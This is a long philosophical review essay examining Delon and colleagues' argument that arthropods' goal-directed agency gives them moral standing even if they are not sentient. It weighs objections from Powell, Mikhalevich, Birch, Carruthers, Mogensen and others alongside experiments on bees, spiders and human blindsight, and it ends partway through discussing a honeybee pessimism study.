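# "Consider the agent in the arthropod": Nicolas Delon and co-authors on agency, uncertain sentience and moral standing

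## The 2020 commentary and the debate it joined

Arthropods are animals with jointed legs and no backbone, such as insects, spiders, crustaceans and centipedes. Animal welfare law mostly excludes them. Debate about whether to include them usually focuses on whether they can feel anything, which biologists have not settled. In *Consider the agent in the arthropod*, Delon, Cook and colleagues (2020) argue that nobody needs to settle this question before taking arthropods into account. They argue that an animal that pursues goals has interests, and that people can frustrate those interests whether or not the animal feels the frustration.

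Nicolas Delon is a philosopher who works on the moral status of animals, and his three co-authors are psychologists. All four gave New College of Florida as their affiliation, though Delon now teaches at the College of Charleston. Peter Cook studies memory, rhythm and emotion, mostly in carnivores; Gordon Bauer studies the senses and behaviour of manatees, dolphins, whales and sea turtles; Heidi Harley studies dolphin cognition. None of the four specialises in insects, and they rely on other people's experiments for the facts about insects. Delon came to the position gradually. In a 2023 interview, Sentientism's *Should non-sentient agents matter too?*, he said he had believed until fairly recently that sentience was probably the only thing that mattered.

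*Animal Sentience* publishes long, peer-reviewed "target articles", each followed by short commentaries that go through editorial review only. The target article's authors may then reply. *Minds without spines* (Mikhalevich and Powell, 2020), the target article here, had drawn thirty-three commentators by the time Mikhalevich and Powell replied. Delon and colleagues made their case in under three pages, which helps explain why they assert some steps that a full article would have had to defend.

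### Sentience, valence and agency

The word "sentience" causes confusion because people use it in two senses, which Browning and Birch (2022) separate in *Animal sentience*, a review of the field. The broad sense is the capacity for any subjective experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. The narrow sense covers only experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, boredom or comfort. Ethicists and lawmakers generally use the narrow sense, as do Mikhalevich and Powell, though the journal's convention is to use the word for the capacity to feel anything.

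Valence is the positive or negative character of a mental state. Pain has negative valence and also feels bad, but philosophers disagree about whether a state could be negative for an animal without feeling like anything. A welfare subject is a being whose life can go better or worse for it. A being has moral standing, or moral status, when it matters morally for its own sake, which limits how others may treat it.

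Delon and colleagues define agency as "a capacity for flexible action based on representations of potential goal states". They contrast a honeybee, which chooses among alternatives to reach a goal and learns from the results, with an air bubble, which rises through water because physical forces push it up and has no other way to rise. They don't define sentience, but they write of valenced states that drive action "without feeling like anything", so their claim covers creatures with no experience of any kind.

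### The case in "Minds without spines"

The philosophers Irina Mikhalevich and Russell Powell set out to explain why arthropods receive almost no protection and to show that the reasons are poor. At the time, the US National Institutes of Health asked researchers only about their use of vertebrates and encouraged them to switch to invertebrates on ethical grounds. The European Union protected octopuses, squid and their relatives, but Mikhalevich and Powell knew of no similar protection for insects anywhere.

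Mikhalevich and Powell trace the exclusion to four causes. People still picture evolution as a ladder with invertebrates near the bottom, although invertebrates do not form a single branch of the tree of life. They assume that a small brain cannot support much of a mind, but nobody knows how many neurons a mind requires. Arthropods look alien and often disgusting, and disgust makes people less willing to believe that an animal feels pain. Regulators also do a poor job of weighing scientific uncertainty against the moral risk of being wrong.

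Mikhalevich and Powell acknowledge, in the case of the evolutionary ladder, that a bad motive for a policy does not make the policy wrong. Their case therefore rests mainly on an argument from consistency. Researchers have tested bees, wasps and spiders with many of the experimental designs used on vertebrates, often with similar results. A sceptic can always propose a simpler mechanism behind a bee's performance, but could also propose one for a pigeon or a very young child, and hardly anyone concludes that pigeons or young children lack minds. Some scientists doubt insect pain because robots can imitate pain behaviour, but Mikhalevich and Powell point out that one of these robots imitates a rodent. They conclude that if such evidence is good enough to protect all vertebrates, it is good enough to protect some invertebrates.

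Several commentators turned the argument around, suggesting that consistency might instead require people to be less sure about vertebrate sentience. Powell and Mikhalevich (2020) replied in *Affective sentience and moral protection* that the evidence for vertebrate sentience goes well beyond the experiments that researchers have repeated on invertebrates. This answers the commentators but may weaken the original argument. If there is much more evidence for vertebrates, a regulator could apply one standard to every animal and still find that fish meet it and beetles don't.

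Delon and colleagues dispute a different premise of the target article, that a creature with no experience has no interests that anyone could set back, and hence no welfare. Mikhalevich and Powell add that the creature must find some things pleasant or unpleasant. They don't accept cognitive ability as a substitute for feeling, because a machine might perform impressive cognitive feats and feel nothing. They present the link between welfare and experience as common ground among theories that disagree about whether a good life consists in pleasure, fulfilled desires or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship.

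There is less agreement on this than that suggests. In *Invertebrate Ethics*, a blog post on the article, the philosopher Roger Crisp, who sympathises with its conclusion, observes that the pleasure theory is the only theory of well-being that clearly requires feeling. If a being with no consciousness walked to the fridge and drank, we would naturally explain its behaviour by a desire for a drink. If fulfilled desires make a life go well, it is not obvious why this one should not count.

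### Acting without knowing

If feeling is what matters, lawmakers have to decide what to do about animals whose feelings are in doubt. The simplest policy is to wait for proof. *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* (Birch, 2017) describes how the European Union nearly rejected that policy for decapods, the order of crustaceans that includes crabs and lobsters. In 2005 an expert panel recommended protecting decapods in laboratories, mainly because of experiments on how morphine affected crabs' defensive responses. A 2008 draft directive adopted the advice. British bioscience organisations objected that the change would add bureaucracy, harm Europe's competitiveness and discourage scientists from replacing vertebrates with invertebrates, and the final directive of 2010 left decapods out.

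The sceptics had reason to doubt the evidence. A later study found no pain relief from morphine in a related crab, and the drug may simply have stopped the animals in the earlier study from moving. By then, however, the laboratory behind the later study had found other signs of pain in decapods, and Birch (2017) complains in *Refining the precautionary framework* that neither the EU nor Britain had responded to them. Evidence of this kind is always fallible, so a government that waits for certainty will wait indefinitely, and if the animals do feel pain, they will suffer in the meantime.

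Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed acting on partial evidence instead. His principle is that where animals face serious harm, a lack of scientific certainty about their sentience is no reason to put off cost-effective protection. He applies it through two rules. The first requires a sound experiment showing at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one species, after which lawmakers should treat that species' whole order as sentient. (An order is a fairly broad biological grouping, such as the octopuses, which include some 300 species.) The second is that lawmakers should bring every order that meets this standard within the scope of animal protection law.

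Birch leaves it to researchers to agree on and revise what counts as a credible indicator. His examples are an animal that learns to dose itself with painkillers, one that avoids places where it was hurt, and one that weighs avoiding harm against other things it wants. Hermit crabs do the last of these. After an electric shock inside their shell, they are less likely to abandon a good shell than a poor one. Birch's rule extends that finding to all of the roughly 15,000 species of decapod. The experiments must meet ordinary scientific standards, but Birch is lenient about inferring sentience from one indicator and generalizing from one species to its order. He defends this leniency on the grounds that good evidence of even a single indicator is hard to get, and demanding more would prolong the delay. He does not presume that every animal is sentient, because research would then have almost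 no bearing on the law, and work on fruit flies and nematode worms would face serious obstacles.

Some critics wanted two independent indicators. Birch partly accommodated them in an amended version, under which a single indicator may justify urgent research and an early review, with protection as the default if no new evidence is found. He also added a clause that lets evidence from two orders extend to a third when their evolutionary relationship supports it.

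Mikhalevich and Powell share Birch's caution but reject his rule of reasoning from one species to its whole order. By that reasoning, lemurs would have language because humans, who are also primates, do. The inference works only if the order's common ancestor had the trait and most of its descendants kept it, and finding that out takes the species-by-species work that Birch wanted to avoid. They add that his principle gives no clear guidance when scientists dispute whether an experiment shows an indicator of sentience, and that it focuses too much on pain, when an animal may have other feelings that matter.

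Birch replied in the same series of commentaries that he chose the taxonomic order for practical reasons. Evidence in one species makes sentience more likely in its relatives, and he thinks the increase justifies precautions. Powell and Mikhalevich object that almost anything raises the probability a little. Having a nervous system raises it for jellyfish, and being alive raises it for plants. They would rather judge each group on its anatomy, ecology and evolutionary history as well as its behaviour, though they accept that this is slower. They also object that the rule would not let findings in octopuses extend to squid. Birch's added clause only partly answers this objection, since it needs evidence from two orders before it applies to a third.

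The lemur example does show that Birch's rule will sometimes give the wrong answer. Birch can accept this, because any cautious rule allows some errors in one direction to avoid worse ones in the other. The dispute then depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Mikhalevich and Powell's best point is that treating an insentient animal as sentient can do harm, because it may delay research that would help people or animals that do feel. They ask why, if it were harmless, we should stop at animals with brains rather than include sponges and green plants.

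Browning and Birch think that wrongly attributing sentience plausibly does much less harm than wrongly denying it. For decapods, they weigh the risk of over-regulating some businesses against live boiling and declawing in an industry that farms at least 250 billion of the animals a year. The comparison is harder for insects. The review essay *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* considers the possibility that insects matter enough in the aggregate to outweigh human interests, and on that assumption a mistaken attribution could do great harm. (Powell and Mikhalevich doubt that anyone can add up welfare across such different creatures.) Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, now asks whether an animal is a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither, and tests whether any precaution is proportionate. Zuradzki, commenting on that version, still wants a better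 justification for giving priority to avoiding under-attribution.

### What Delon and colleagues claim

Precaution was also of limited use to anyone worried about insects. In 2017 Birch judged that octopuses, decapods and many orders of bony fish met his standard, but that many orders of arthropod did not yet. Defenders of those arthropods could look for more evidence of feeling or deny that moral standing depended on it. Early in the debate over "Minds without spines", Neil Levy chose the second option in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious* (2020). He proposed giving up the idea that moral standing requires phenomenal consciousness, since doubt about arthropod consciousness remained intellectually respectable. Delon and colleagues also rejected that requirement, and proposed agency as an alternative basis for moral standing.

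Delon and his co-authors argue that arthropods can have moral standing even if they are not sentient, because they can be agents, with goals and therefore interests that others can frustrate. They hold that such agency is sufficient for moral status and obliges people to consider arthropods' welfare. Powell and Mikhalevich reject this view because they think frustrating a goal does not harm a being that cannot feel the frustration.

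Delon and colleagues reject the requirement that an animal be sentient to have moral standing. This goes further than asking people to weigh agency alongside sentience, which many philosophers could accept with little change to their views because they already let agency add to the claims of sentient animals. If scientists proved that an insect felt nothing, it would still have standing on the commentary's thesis as long as it was an agent, whereas it would have none if agency only strengthened the claims of sentient animals. Delon and colleagues say explicitly that talk of invertebrate welfare would still make sense if people knew that the animals could not be sentient.

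Delon and his co-authors also raise the possibility that agency is necessary as well as sufficient for moral standing, with sentience only an enhancing factor. This would exclude a creature that suffers but cannot act on goals, a result they do not discuss. Their main argument does not need this stronger claim. Delon's later, single-authored *Agential value* defends a more inclusive position, on which all sentient beings and all agents have welfare and moral status.

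Even if the question is agency rather than sentience, someone still has to show that a given arthropod represents goals and acts on them flexibly. Delon and colleagues concede that much more evidence is needed about how arthropods evaluate the possible results of their actions. They believe that many species already pass the threshold, based largely on studies that Mikhalevich and Powell had collected as evidence of feeling. They leave to later work how much an insect's interests should count and what those interests would require of farmers, researchers and pest controllers.

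## The argument that agency is enough for moral standing

Delon and colleagues don't number the steps of their argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. An animal can act flexibly in pursuit of goals without being sentient.
2. An animal that acts in this way is an agent, with goals that others can frustrate.
3. Frustrating an agent's goals sets back its interests, even if it feels nothing.
4. Interests of this kind count morally, for the sake of the animal that has them.

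It follows that an agent has moral standing whether or not it is sentient.

Their example is an ant that recognises a stimulus it previously met together with bodily harm, and moves away. If this ant feels nothing and someone blocks its escape, the premises imply that it has a goal, loses something by failing to reach it, and so gives the person a reason to let it go. Critics reject different premises. Wilcox (2020), in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, holds that anything that really acts on goals must be able to feel, so an unfeeling ant could not be an agent. Powell and Mikhalevich think that an unfeeling ant would lose nothing by failing. Carruthers, in *Invertebrate Minds* (2007), grants that insects have desires that people can frustrate, but denies that this gives anyone a duty to insects.

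Delon and colleagues argue at length for the first premise, citing evidence that people can perceive, learn and decide without awareness. That premise is compatible with sentientism, the view that all and only sentient beings have moral standing. They suggest that anyone who treats sentience as the criterion, and agency as only an addition to it, is assuming that agency requires sentience. But a sentientist need not assume this. Powell and Mikhalevich allow that robots pursue goals without feeling anything, and deny that those goals matter. The argument therefore depends on the third and fourth premises, which Delon and colleagues defend much less thoroughly.

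Delon and colleagues hold that agency is sufficient for moral standing and suggest that it may be necessary too. They also make a more cautious claim, that people can coherently treat agency as an independent source of standing. That claim is not enough to show that an unfeeling ant has standing, because agency might contribute something that sentience does not, but only in conscious creatures. To include the ant, they need the stronger claim that agency is sufficient.

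Sufficiency is also what Delon defends in *Agential value*, which he summarised for a symposium in 2023. He builds the case from three claims:

- **Welfare:** a being has moral status if it is a welfare subject, and not otherwise.
- **Agential Welfare:** being an agent gives a being some of the interests that count morally. Promoting them is good for the one who has them, and frustrating them is bad, as far as it goes.
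- **Agential Value:** some things are good or bad for a subject because they promote its aims, or because they involve exercising agency, as planning, exploring and playing do.

Agential Value supports Agential Welfare. If agents have interests of this kind, they are welfare subjects, and by the first claim they have moral status. Including the exercise of agency goes beyond the commentary, where the harm lies in frustrated goals. A caged animal with all the food it wants may have few frustrated desires, but it has lost the chance to explore, which Delon can count as a loss in its own right.

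Delon concedes that he has not given a complete argument. He thinks we can conceive of beings that lack sentience but whose lives are "sites of valence", and that such beings would have some moral status if they existed, but he leaves open what follows if none do. He thinks the main question is whether valence requires sentience, and argues that it does not. He also shares his opponents' assumption that only welfare subjects have moral status, so if unfelt valence turns out not to be good or bad for anyone, he has no other argument for his conclusion.

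### Whether agents must be able to feel

Wilcox agrees that agency is sufficient for moral status, and adds that it is necessary. He avoids excluding any sentient animal by arguing that all sentient beings are agents and all agents are sentient. He calls this claim the Co-Extension Thesis.

The step from agency to sentience is the half of Wilcox's argument that threatens Delon's position. Wilcox defines an agent as a being capable of intentional action, and so of acting for a reason. Such a reason combines a desire with a belief, or with something that works like a belief, such as a mental map. Some desires are only for means, such as wanting to open the fridge to get food, but a being with only those desires would have no motive to act. An agent must therefore have at least one final desire, a desire for something for its own sake. On attitudinal accounts of pleasure, an experience is pleasant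 because it satisfies a final desire. Wilcox concludes that if such accounts are right, a being with final desires can have pleasant feelings and is therefore sentient.

The last step is doubtful. An attitudinal account covers what makes an experience pleasant, but leaves open whether a given creature has experiences at all. The unfeeling ant might want to get away for no further reason, and succeed, without having any experience that its desire could make pleasant. Wilcox himself accepts that a desire can occur without feeling, and uses the example of an imaginary man who has no visual experience but catches balls and finds his way about as well as anyone. That man is conscious in other respects, but the example makes it harder to insist that acting for reasons always involves feeling.

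A more modest doubt is whether any agents without consciousness actually exist. Mikhalevich and Powell point out that showing some human processing is unconscious is far from showing that there are active, flexible creatures with no consciousness at all. If there are none, the commentary's thesis might be true without extending moral standing to any animal that sentientism excludes. The thesis could still be useful, because a regulator could establish that an insect was an agent without first settling what it felt. Wilcox's theory would have the same practical advantage, since on his view evidence of agency is also evidence of sentience.

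Perry (2024), in *Why Sentience Should be the Only Basis of Moral Status*, objects to adding agency, empathy or sociality as grounds for moral status because a theory based on sentience alone avoids redundant concepts and explains more. The redundancy objection is a good one if every agent is sentient. If some agents feel nothing, a theory based on sentience alone leaves out those agents, and the question is whether they matter morally. Wilcox would also dispute that sentience explains more. He thinks people can wrong an animal by overriding its choices even when this does not reduce its welfare, and it is hard to see how the animal's capacity for pleasure and pain would explain that.

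### Whether unfelt frustration is bad for anyone

Delon and colleagues defend the third premise with desire-satisfaction theory, which holds that an individual's life goes better when its desires are fulfilled, whether or not it feels any satisfaction. A parent who wants her children to flourish gets what she wants if they flourish, even if she never hears of it. They add that if some further mental state were needed, an unfelt one could be enough. For example, the ant's motivational system might register the failure, mark the situation as "to be avoided" and revise its plan.

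Powell and Mikhalevich answer that a creature without feelings would not find it frustrating to fail at a goal or rewarding to achieve one, so its beliefs and desires would produce no "subjective harms" and give it no moral status. This reply to a desire theorist is incomplete, because the theorist holds that some harms are not subjective in this sense. Their reply to the suggestion that agency is easier to detect is stronger. They argue that beliefs and desires are also hard to infer from behaviour, and that scientists can study affective states (emotions and other states with a positive or negative character) through the effects of those states.

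Desire-satisfaction theory still doesn't give Delon and colleagues all the support they need. Its standard examples concern conscious people who are unaware that a desire has been fulfilled or frustrated. These examples show that welfare can depend on more than how a life feels, but they leave open whether anything can be good for a being that has never felt anything. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers suggests that consciousness is what allows fulfilled desires, knowledge and friendship to have value for someone, though he calls the idea speculative. If so, the parent would benefit from her children's success, but the unfeeling ant would not benefit from its escape.

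Another worry is about what counts as a desire. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, distinguishes a thin sense, in which we desire whatever we intentionally try to bring about, from a richer one, in which what we desire must tend to stir some positive feeling in us. He thinks only desires in the richer sense bear on welfare. People sometimes act purely from duty, with no positive feeling about what they are doing, and we naturally describe this as acting against their own interests. If desires in the thin sense counted, people would benefit from doing their duty simply because they had set out to do it.

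Mogensen also appeals to the idea that what is good for someone must resonate with them. A possible counterexample is a burnt-out lawyer who believes that moving to a small town near his family would be good for him but feels nothing about the prospect. Mogensen replies that burnout is hiding a feeling the lawyer is still disposed to have. If the lawyer were full of energy and became glum whenever he visited the town, we would think he was wrong about what was good for him.

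The ant presumably has desires only in the thin sense, unless unfelt valence is enough for something more. Mogensen discusses a character from the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man disposed to switch on any radio he finds off, who gets no enjoyment from it and sees no good in it. His disposition causes his behaviour without making it sensible. Chalmers thinks the man does want the radios on, and has at least a weak reason to turn the knob. Mogensen thinks that either a feeling or a belief that the action was worthwhile would make it intelligible. Delon and colleagues have to say that the ant's representation of a stimulus as bad is enough like such a feeling or belief, although the ant neither feels the badness nor judges that anything is bad. If the representation only makes the ant turn away, it is hard to see how the ant differs from the man with the radios.

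Van der Deijl (2025), in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, gives another reason to think the unfeeling ant has no interests. He uses "sentience" for any experience at all, and argues that if there is something it is like to be a creature, being that creature is good, bad or neutral, so it has a level of welfare, even if that level is zero. He imagines a choice between installing a module to give an unfeeling robot a pleasant inner life and treating a conscious being whose experience is entirely neutral. He thinks the conscious being already has a claim to the improvement, while the robot has no "sake" for which anyone could act.

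That judgment is plausible, but a desire theorist can explain it differently. The robot in the example need not have any goals, and if it had some, the theorist could assign it a level of welfare based on how many it achieved. Van der Deijl does not try to rule this out. He aims to find the best version of sentientism, not to persuade people who ground moral status in agency.

### Kagan's robots

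Delon and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argues in *How to Count Animals* (2019) that agency can give moral standing without sentience. Kagan imagines a planet of machines that have evolved by themselves and have families, art and politics, although we know from our best science that they experience nothing. A human scientist captures a young one and prepares to cut it open, while its mother pleads for its life. Most readers will feel that the scientist should stop.

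The robots in the example lack feeling, but they have much more than agency. They talk, raise children and object to what is happening to them. In any creature we have met, a mother's pleading would be overwhelming evidence of distress, and it is hard to disregard that evidence because a philosopher has stipulated that there is no distress. Far fewer people would object if the scientist were dismantling a machine that only avoided stimuli previously paired with damage, and that machine is the closer match for the ant. Kagan's defenders could say that simple agents matter less, and that we are poor at intuiting small amounts of moral weight. This may be so, but then the intuition about the robots gives little support to the claim about ants.

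Intuitions about such cases are also unstable. Chalmers considers "zombies", beings as similar to humans as possible but without consciousness, and judges that a runaway trolley should hit five of them rather than one conscious human. He is unsure about the choice between a conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies, but in practice he would kill the chicken, partly because he is not certain enough that zombies don't matter. The same uncertainty could explain some of our reluctance to cut open the robot.

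Chalmers has a firmer view about "Vulcans", who are conscious and have projects such as advancing science, but never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. Delon uses the same case against sentientism. It counts against requiring felt valence, but it cannot show that a creature with no experience matters, because Vulcans are conscious. Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, argues that the case still gives some reason to doubt that consciousness is required. When we ask why Vulcans matter, the natural answers are that they think in sophisticated ways and register whether their interests are advancing, and a zombie could do both. Shepherd is also drawn to the opposite verdict, which the philosopher David DeGrazia reaches about angels who have aims but no feelings. DeGrazia thinks a being that does not care emotionally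 about its aims has nothing at stake.

Mogensen offers an explanation of why Vulcans and Kagan's robots might matter even if nothing can be good or bad for them. He imagines an agent called Artemis, possibly a robot, who reflects on her reasons, makes reasonably accurate judgments of value, understands her options and has not been manipulated into her values. She could fit this description without having emotions, and Mogensen argues that she may therefore have no welfare. People could still wrong her by interfering with her decisions.

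Mogensen supports this by appealing to our duties to other people. It is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew, even for the housemate's own good, and it is still wrong if the housemate is vegan for moral reasons rather than to live a better life. So respecting people's choices cannot be just a way of protecting their welfare or letting them protect it. He also thinks it would be wrong to kill any number of agents like Artemis to give a hamster a berry.

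If Mogensen is right, some beings without welfare have moral standing, which contradicts Delon's assumption that only welfare subjects do. But the argument gives little support for the moral standing of insects. An ant does not reflect on its reasons or judge what is worth doing, so it fails Mogensen's conditions for autonomy. It could still be autonomous, because he claims only that the conditions are sufficient. He is also undecided about whether an autonomous agent could lack consciousness. One reason for doubt is that seeing snow in the garden seems to justify believing that it has snowed partly because of what the experience is like. If so, an agent without experience might have no justified beliefs to act on.

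### Whether insects' interests give anyone duties

Carruthers supports the third premise better than Delon and colleagues do, although he rejects their conclusion. He argues that pain matters morally because its subject wants it to stop. Some patients on morphine report that their pain feels as it did before but no longer bothers them, and we stop feeling sorry for them. Carruthers infers that frustrated desire is the proper object of sympathy, and that the important question about an animal is whether it has beliefs and desires. He thinks that bees and jumping spiders do, because of how they navigate.

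The morphine case is not decisive, because the drug changes two things. The patients stop wanting the pain to end, and they also stop finding it awful. Powell and Mikhalevich could say that the awfulness was what mattered, and that it was a feeling.

Carruthers grants that insects have frustrated desires but denies that anyone must care about them. He argues that we can sympathise with a creature without being obliged to. A judge need not feel for the murderer she sentences, and a man whose family has been killed need not feel for the killer he finds sinking in quicksand. Carruthers admits that insects, unlike these criminals, are innocent, but he says that being an invertebrate might cancel the claim to sympathy just as guilt does. He gives no independent reason to believe this. He treats it as a fixed point that insects make no direct claims on us, and he calls the opposite belief a serious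 moral perversion. In his view, a boy who pulls the legs off ants for fun does wrong because of what it does to the boy's character.

Carruthers prefers contractualism, on which morality consists roughly of rules that rational agents could agree on. Standing then belongs to those who can reflect on general rules, and Carruthers extends it to all human beings because he thinks a moral system that left some out would be unstable. This excludes ants, as he wants, but he also gives up, or greatly weakens, the belief that dogs, horses and apes make direct claims on us. Few opponents of the commentary would accept that, and Powell and Mikhalevich certainly would not. Carruthers also acknowledges that utilitarians who count frustrated desires will find it hard to exclude insects. Delon and colleagues reply to him only that agency can be a criterion of moral standing. They could have added that his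 grounds for excluding ants also exclude dogs.

Someone might instead accept that unfeeling agents have interests but hold that interests create duties only when the agent is conscious. Mogensen worries that such views resemble prejudice, since the same setback would matter in a conscious creature but not in an unconscious one. This worry has force only if the setback really is the same in both, which a sentientist will deny.

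### Where agency begins

Powell and Mikhalevich's other objection is that agency is too common. Robots, plants, slime moulds and bacteria can all "represent" goals in some sense and adjust their behaviour to some degree. A slime mould can find its way through a maze, and a mimosa plant stops reacting to a repeated stimulus. A theory that gives moral standing to agents therefore seems to include them all.

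Delon and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They suggest that there is "perhaps a minimal threshold" of integration and flexibility, and that arthropods above it have nervous systems that represent their own bodies, link those representations to positive or negative representations of the environment, and use them flexibly to make decisions. Powell and Mikhalevich's summary of the view omits these conditions. A bacterium swimming towards food plausibly fails to meet them, since nothing it does requires it to represent its own body, and the mimosa probably fails too. Slime moulds are a less clear case, because they can solve a maze by growing towards food and withdrawing from dead ends, without representing the whole maze.

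Robots are harder to exclude, because an engineer could build one that tracks the state of its own parts, maps its surroundings, marks some places as dangerous and chooses its route accordingly. Delon accepts that some robots could have moral status, so he need not treat this as a refutation. But the example counts heavily against the commentary's threshold for anyone who finds it absurd that such a simple machine could matter morally.

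It is also unclear why the threshold should matter morally. Integration and flexibility come in degrees, so why would a little more of either turn a mechanism that nobody need consider into a creature with interests? A sentientist can answer that things start to matter to an animal at the point where it begins to feel. Mikhalevich and Powell admit that nobody knows where that point is, so they are no better placed to draw the line, but they can explain more clearly what it would separate. Delon and colleagues might reply that valence plays this role in their theory, but the question would then again be whether unfelt valence can be good or bad for anyone.

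Carruthers's standard for having a mind is more exact, and Delon and colleagues could borrow it. He requires a creature to have separate states of belief and desire, built from parts that can recombine and that affect what it does. He rejects the looser view that a system has beliefs and desires whenever it is useful to describe it that way, because that would include a thermostat. A bee meets his standard if it uses the same information about where nectar is to fly out when it wants nectar and to fly back when it wants the hive. The Australian digger wasp fails it, at least when building her nest, because she constructs an elaborate tower in fixed stages, cannot make a minor repair, and does not adjust when an experimenter buries the tower in sand. This standard would exclude bacteria and thermostats, but it would also leave the standing of many arthropods in doubt until someone tested what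 they can do.

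## What experiments on people and arthropods can show

Delon and colleagues' argument depends on the empirical claims that complex behaviour can occur without awareness and that some arthropods represent goals and act on them flexibly. They support the first claim mainly with studies of people.

### Acting without awareness

Damage to the visual cortex can leave people blind in part of their visual field. In the 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues studied one such patient, D.B., who said he saw nothing in the blind area. When they asked him to guess, he could reach towards a light there and tell a horizontal line from a vertical one far more often than he would have by chance. Weiskrantz called this blindsight. Delon and colleagues cite his 1995 article and list movement, location, orientation and colour among the features such patients can discriminate.

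Researchers still disagree about whether these patients see nothing. Weiskrantz acknowledged that some of them vaguely sense that something has happened, though they would not call it seeing. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that blindsight is badly degraded conscious vision. On his view, a patient has a faint experience but doesn't think it counts as seeing, and so answers "no" when asked whether anything was there. The same patient scores well when forced to choose between two answers, because such caution is no longer possible. But Azzopardi and Cowey reported in 1997 that one much-studied patient did better in forced choices than caution alone could explain. Even if Weiskrantz's reading is right, the patients in these tests make simple discriminations when prompted, which is much less than pursuing a goal.

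The evidence on complex decisions comes from five experiments by Dijksterhuis (2004), in *Think Different*. In the first, 63 students read 48 attributes of four imaginary apartments in Amsterdam, shown on a screen in random order for four seconds each. The best apartment had eight good features and four bad ones, the worst had the reverse, and the other two had six of each. Some students rated the apartments immediately, some after thinking about them for a few minutes, and some after spending the same time on a distracting task. Dijksterhuis measured how much higher each student rated the best apartment than the worst. Over the first three experiments, which also included a choice of roommates, the distracted students made the best decisions, and he concluded that they had gone on thinking unconsciously.

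Later studies have mostly failed to support this result. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, point out that the design is prone to chance findings, because each person makes only one decision and different people are tested in each condition. They had 399 students choose once after deliberating and once after three minutes of word puzzles, under the conditions that supporters of the theory had identified as most favourable to it. Distraction gave no advantage. When they pooled the earlier research, the positive results came only from studies with small samples. Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks (2015), in *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, found no significant benefit for medical decisions either. The question is not quite settled, since Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt (2021), in *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious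 Thought Effect*, tested 822 people and found the effect in two of three experiments. But an effect this inconsistent is poor support for the claim that processes outside awareness improve complex decisions.

Delon and colleagues also say that basic learning occurs outside awareness in people and needs no sentience in "autonomous systems". Their source is a book on machine learning, which is relevant to the claim about autonomous systems but not to the one about people.

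Even if all the human findings were secure, they would still come from conscious people. D.B. heard the question, understood it and wanted to cooperate, and the unseen light only helped him answer. The students in Amsterdam read every attribute consciously and knew that they would have to choose. In both cases, an unconscious process helped someone who was conscious of the goal. If every part of a task can run unconsciously on some occasion, it doesn't follow that all of them can do so at once, in a creature that has never been conscious of anything. Mikhalevich and Powell pointed out this gap. Delon and colleagues grant that much of people's weighing of possible outcomes seems to involve conscious access.

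Browning and Birch describe a hypothesis, based on research on people, that consciously perceiving a stimulus makes certain kinds of learning about it easier. These include quickly reversing a learned rule, connecting two events separated by a pause (such as a tone and a puff of air to the eye a second later), and learning from the results of one's own actions. Delon and colleagues treat the last of these as a sign of agency in bees. If the hypothesis is correct, consciousness helps people produce some of the behaviour that best shows agency. This wouldn't prove that agency requires consciousness, because another species might manage the same learning in a different way. Honeybees can connect a smell with an event that follows after a pause, but Browning and Birch don't regard this alone as strong evidence that bees are conscious.

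Delon and colleagues can therefore draw only the modest conclusion from the human studies that sentience is not *logically* necessary for most behaviour. This is probably true, but experiments were hardly needed to show it.

### Goals in bees and spiders

When a honeybee leaves a new feeding place, it turns back to face it and flies in arcs, which lets it learn the surroundings. Wei, Rafalko and Dyer found in 2002 that bees make these learning flights longer when the food is sweeter. Delon and colleagues cite the study as evidence that honeybees decide among alternatives to reach their goals. It is an odd choice, because a fixed link between the taste of sugar and the length of the flight would produce the same sensible behavior. The bee would not need to represent the feeder as somewhere to return to.

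Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia*, which hunt other spiders, provide better evidence. Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson placed *Portia* within sight of prey, with two routes available but only one leading to it. To reach the prey, the spider had to climb down, lose sight of it and sometimes walk past the start of the wrong route. The spiders chose the correct route more often than expected by chance. Because the prey was out of sight, they could not simply have been moving towards it.

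A simpler rule could still explain much of this. Later work by Tarsitano and Richard Andrew on where the spiders look suggests that *Portia* follows a path with its eyes and turns back when it meets a gap. It could then head for the place where its gaze stopped, without representing the whole route. But a spider following this rule still has to retain something about the route after the prey is out of sight, and use it to choose between directions. That is closer to acting on a represented goal than anything the learning flights require.

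The biologist Andrew Crump has described the strongest recent study of trade-offs, which he co-authored in 2022. The team gave bumblebees four feeders, two of them heated. The bees avoided the heated feeders when all four held equally sweet sugar water, but often chose them when their solution was sweeter. The bees used their memory of which feeders were hot to decide where to feed, so they were not just recoiling from heat.

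Crump takes this as a sign of pain, because the trade-off happens in the brain, where people's pain also arises. For Delon's purposes, it is enough that the bees weigh heat against sugar. They could do so with a simple rule. A bee could give each feeder a positive value for its sugar and a negative one for its heat, add them up and fly to the feeder with the higher total. Whether that amounts to agency depends on how demanding the definition is. The bee would have something like valence, and its choices would change with circumstances, but it need not represent any outcome it is trying to bring about. On Carruthers's stricter standard, it would also have to combine the same information with different desires, which this experiment did not test.

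### The shaken bees

An experiment that many authors cite as evidence of insect emotion shows most clearly how hard such results are to interpret. In *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*, Bateson, Desire and colleagues (2011) borrowed a test from animal welfare research. The test measures whether animals, like anxious people, tend to interpret ambiguous information as bad news.

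The researchers taught harnessed honeybees to extend their mouthparts to one blend of two odours, which brought sugar. A blend with the proportions reversed brought either bitter quinine or weaker sugar. They then shook half the bees for a minute, to imitate an attack on the hive, and offered every bee both blends and three intermediate ones, without any reward. The 78 shaken bees were less likely than the 69 controls to respond to the reversed blend and to the intermediate blend nearest to it. Both groups responded equally to the first blend. In a separate group of bees, shaking also lowered the levels of dopamine, octopamine and serotonin in the blood.

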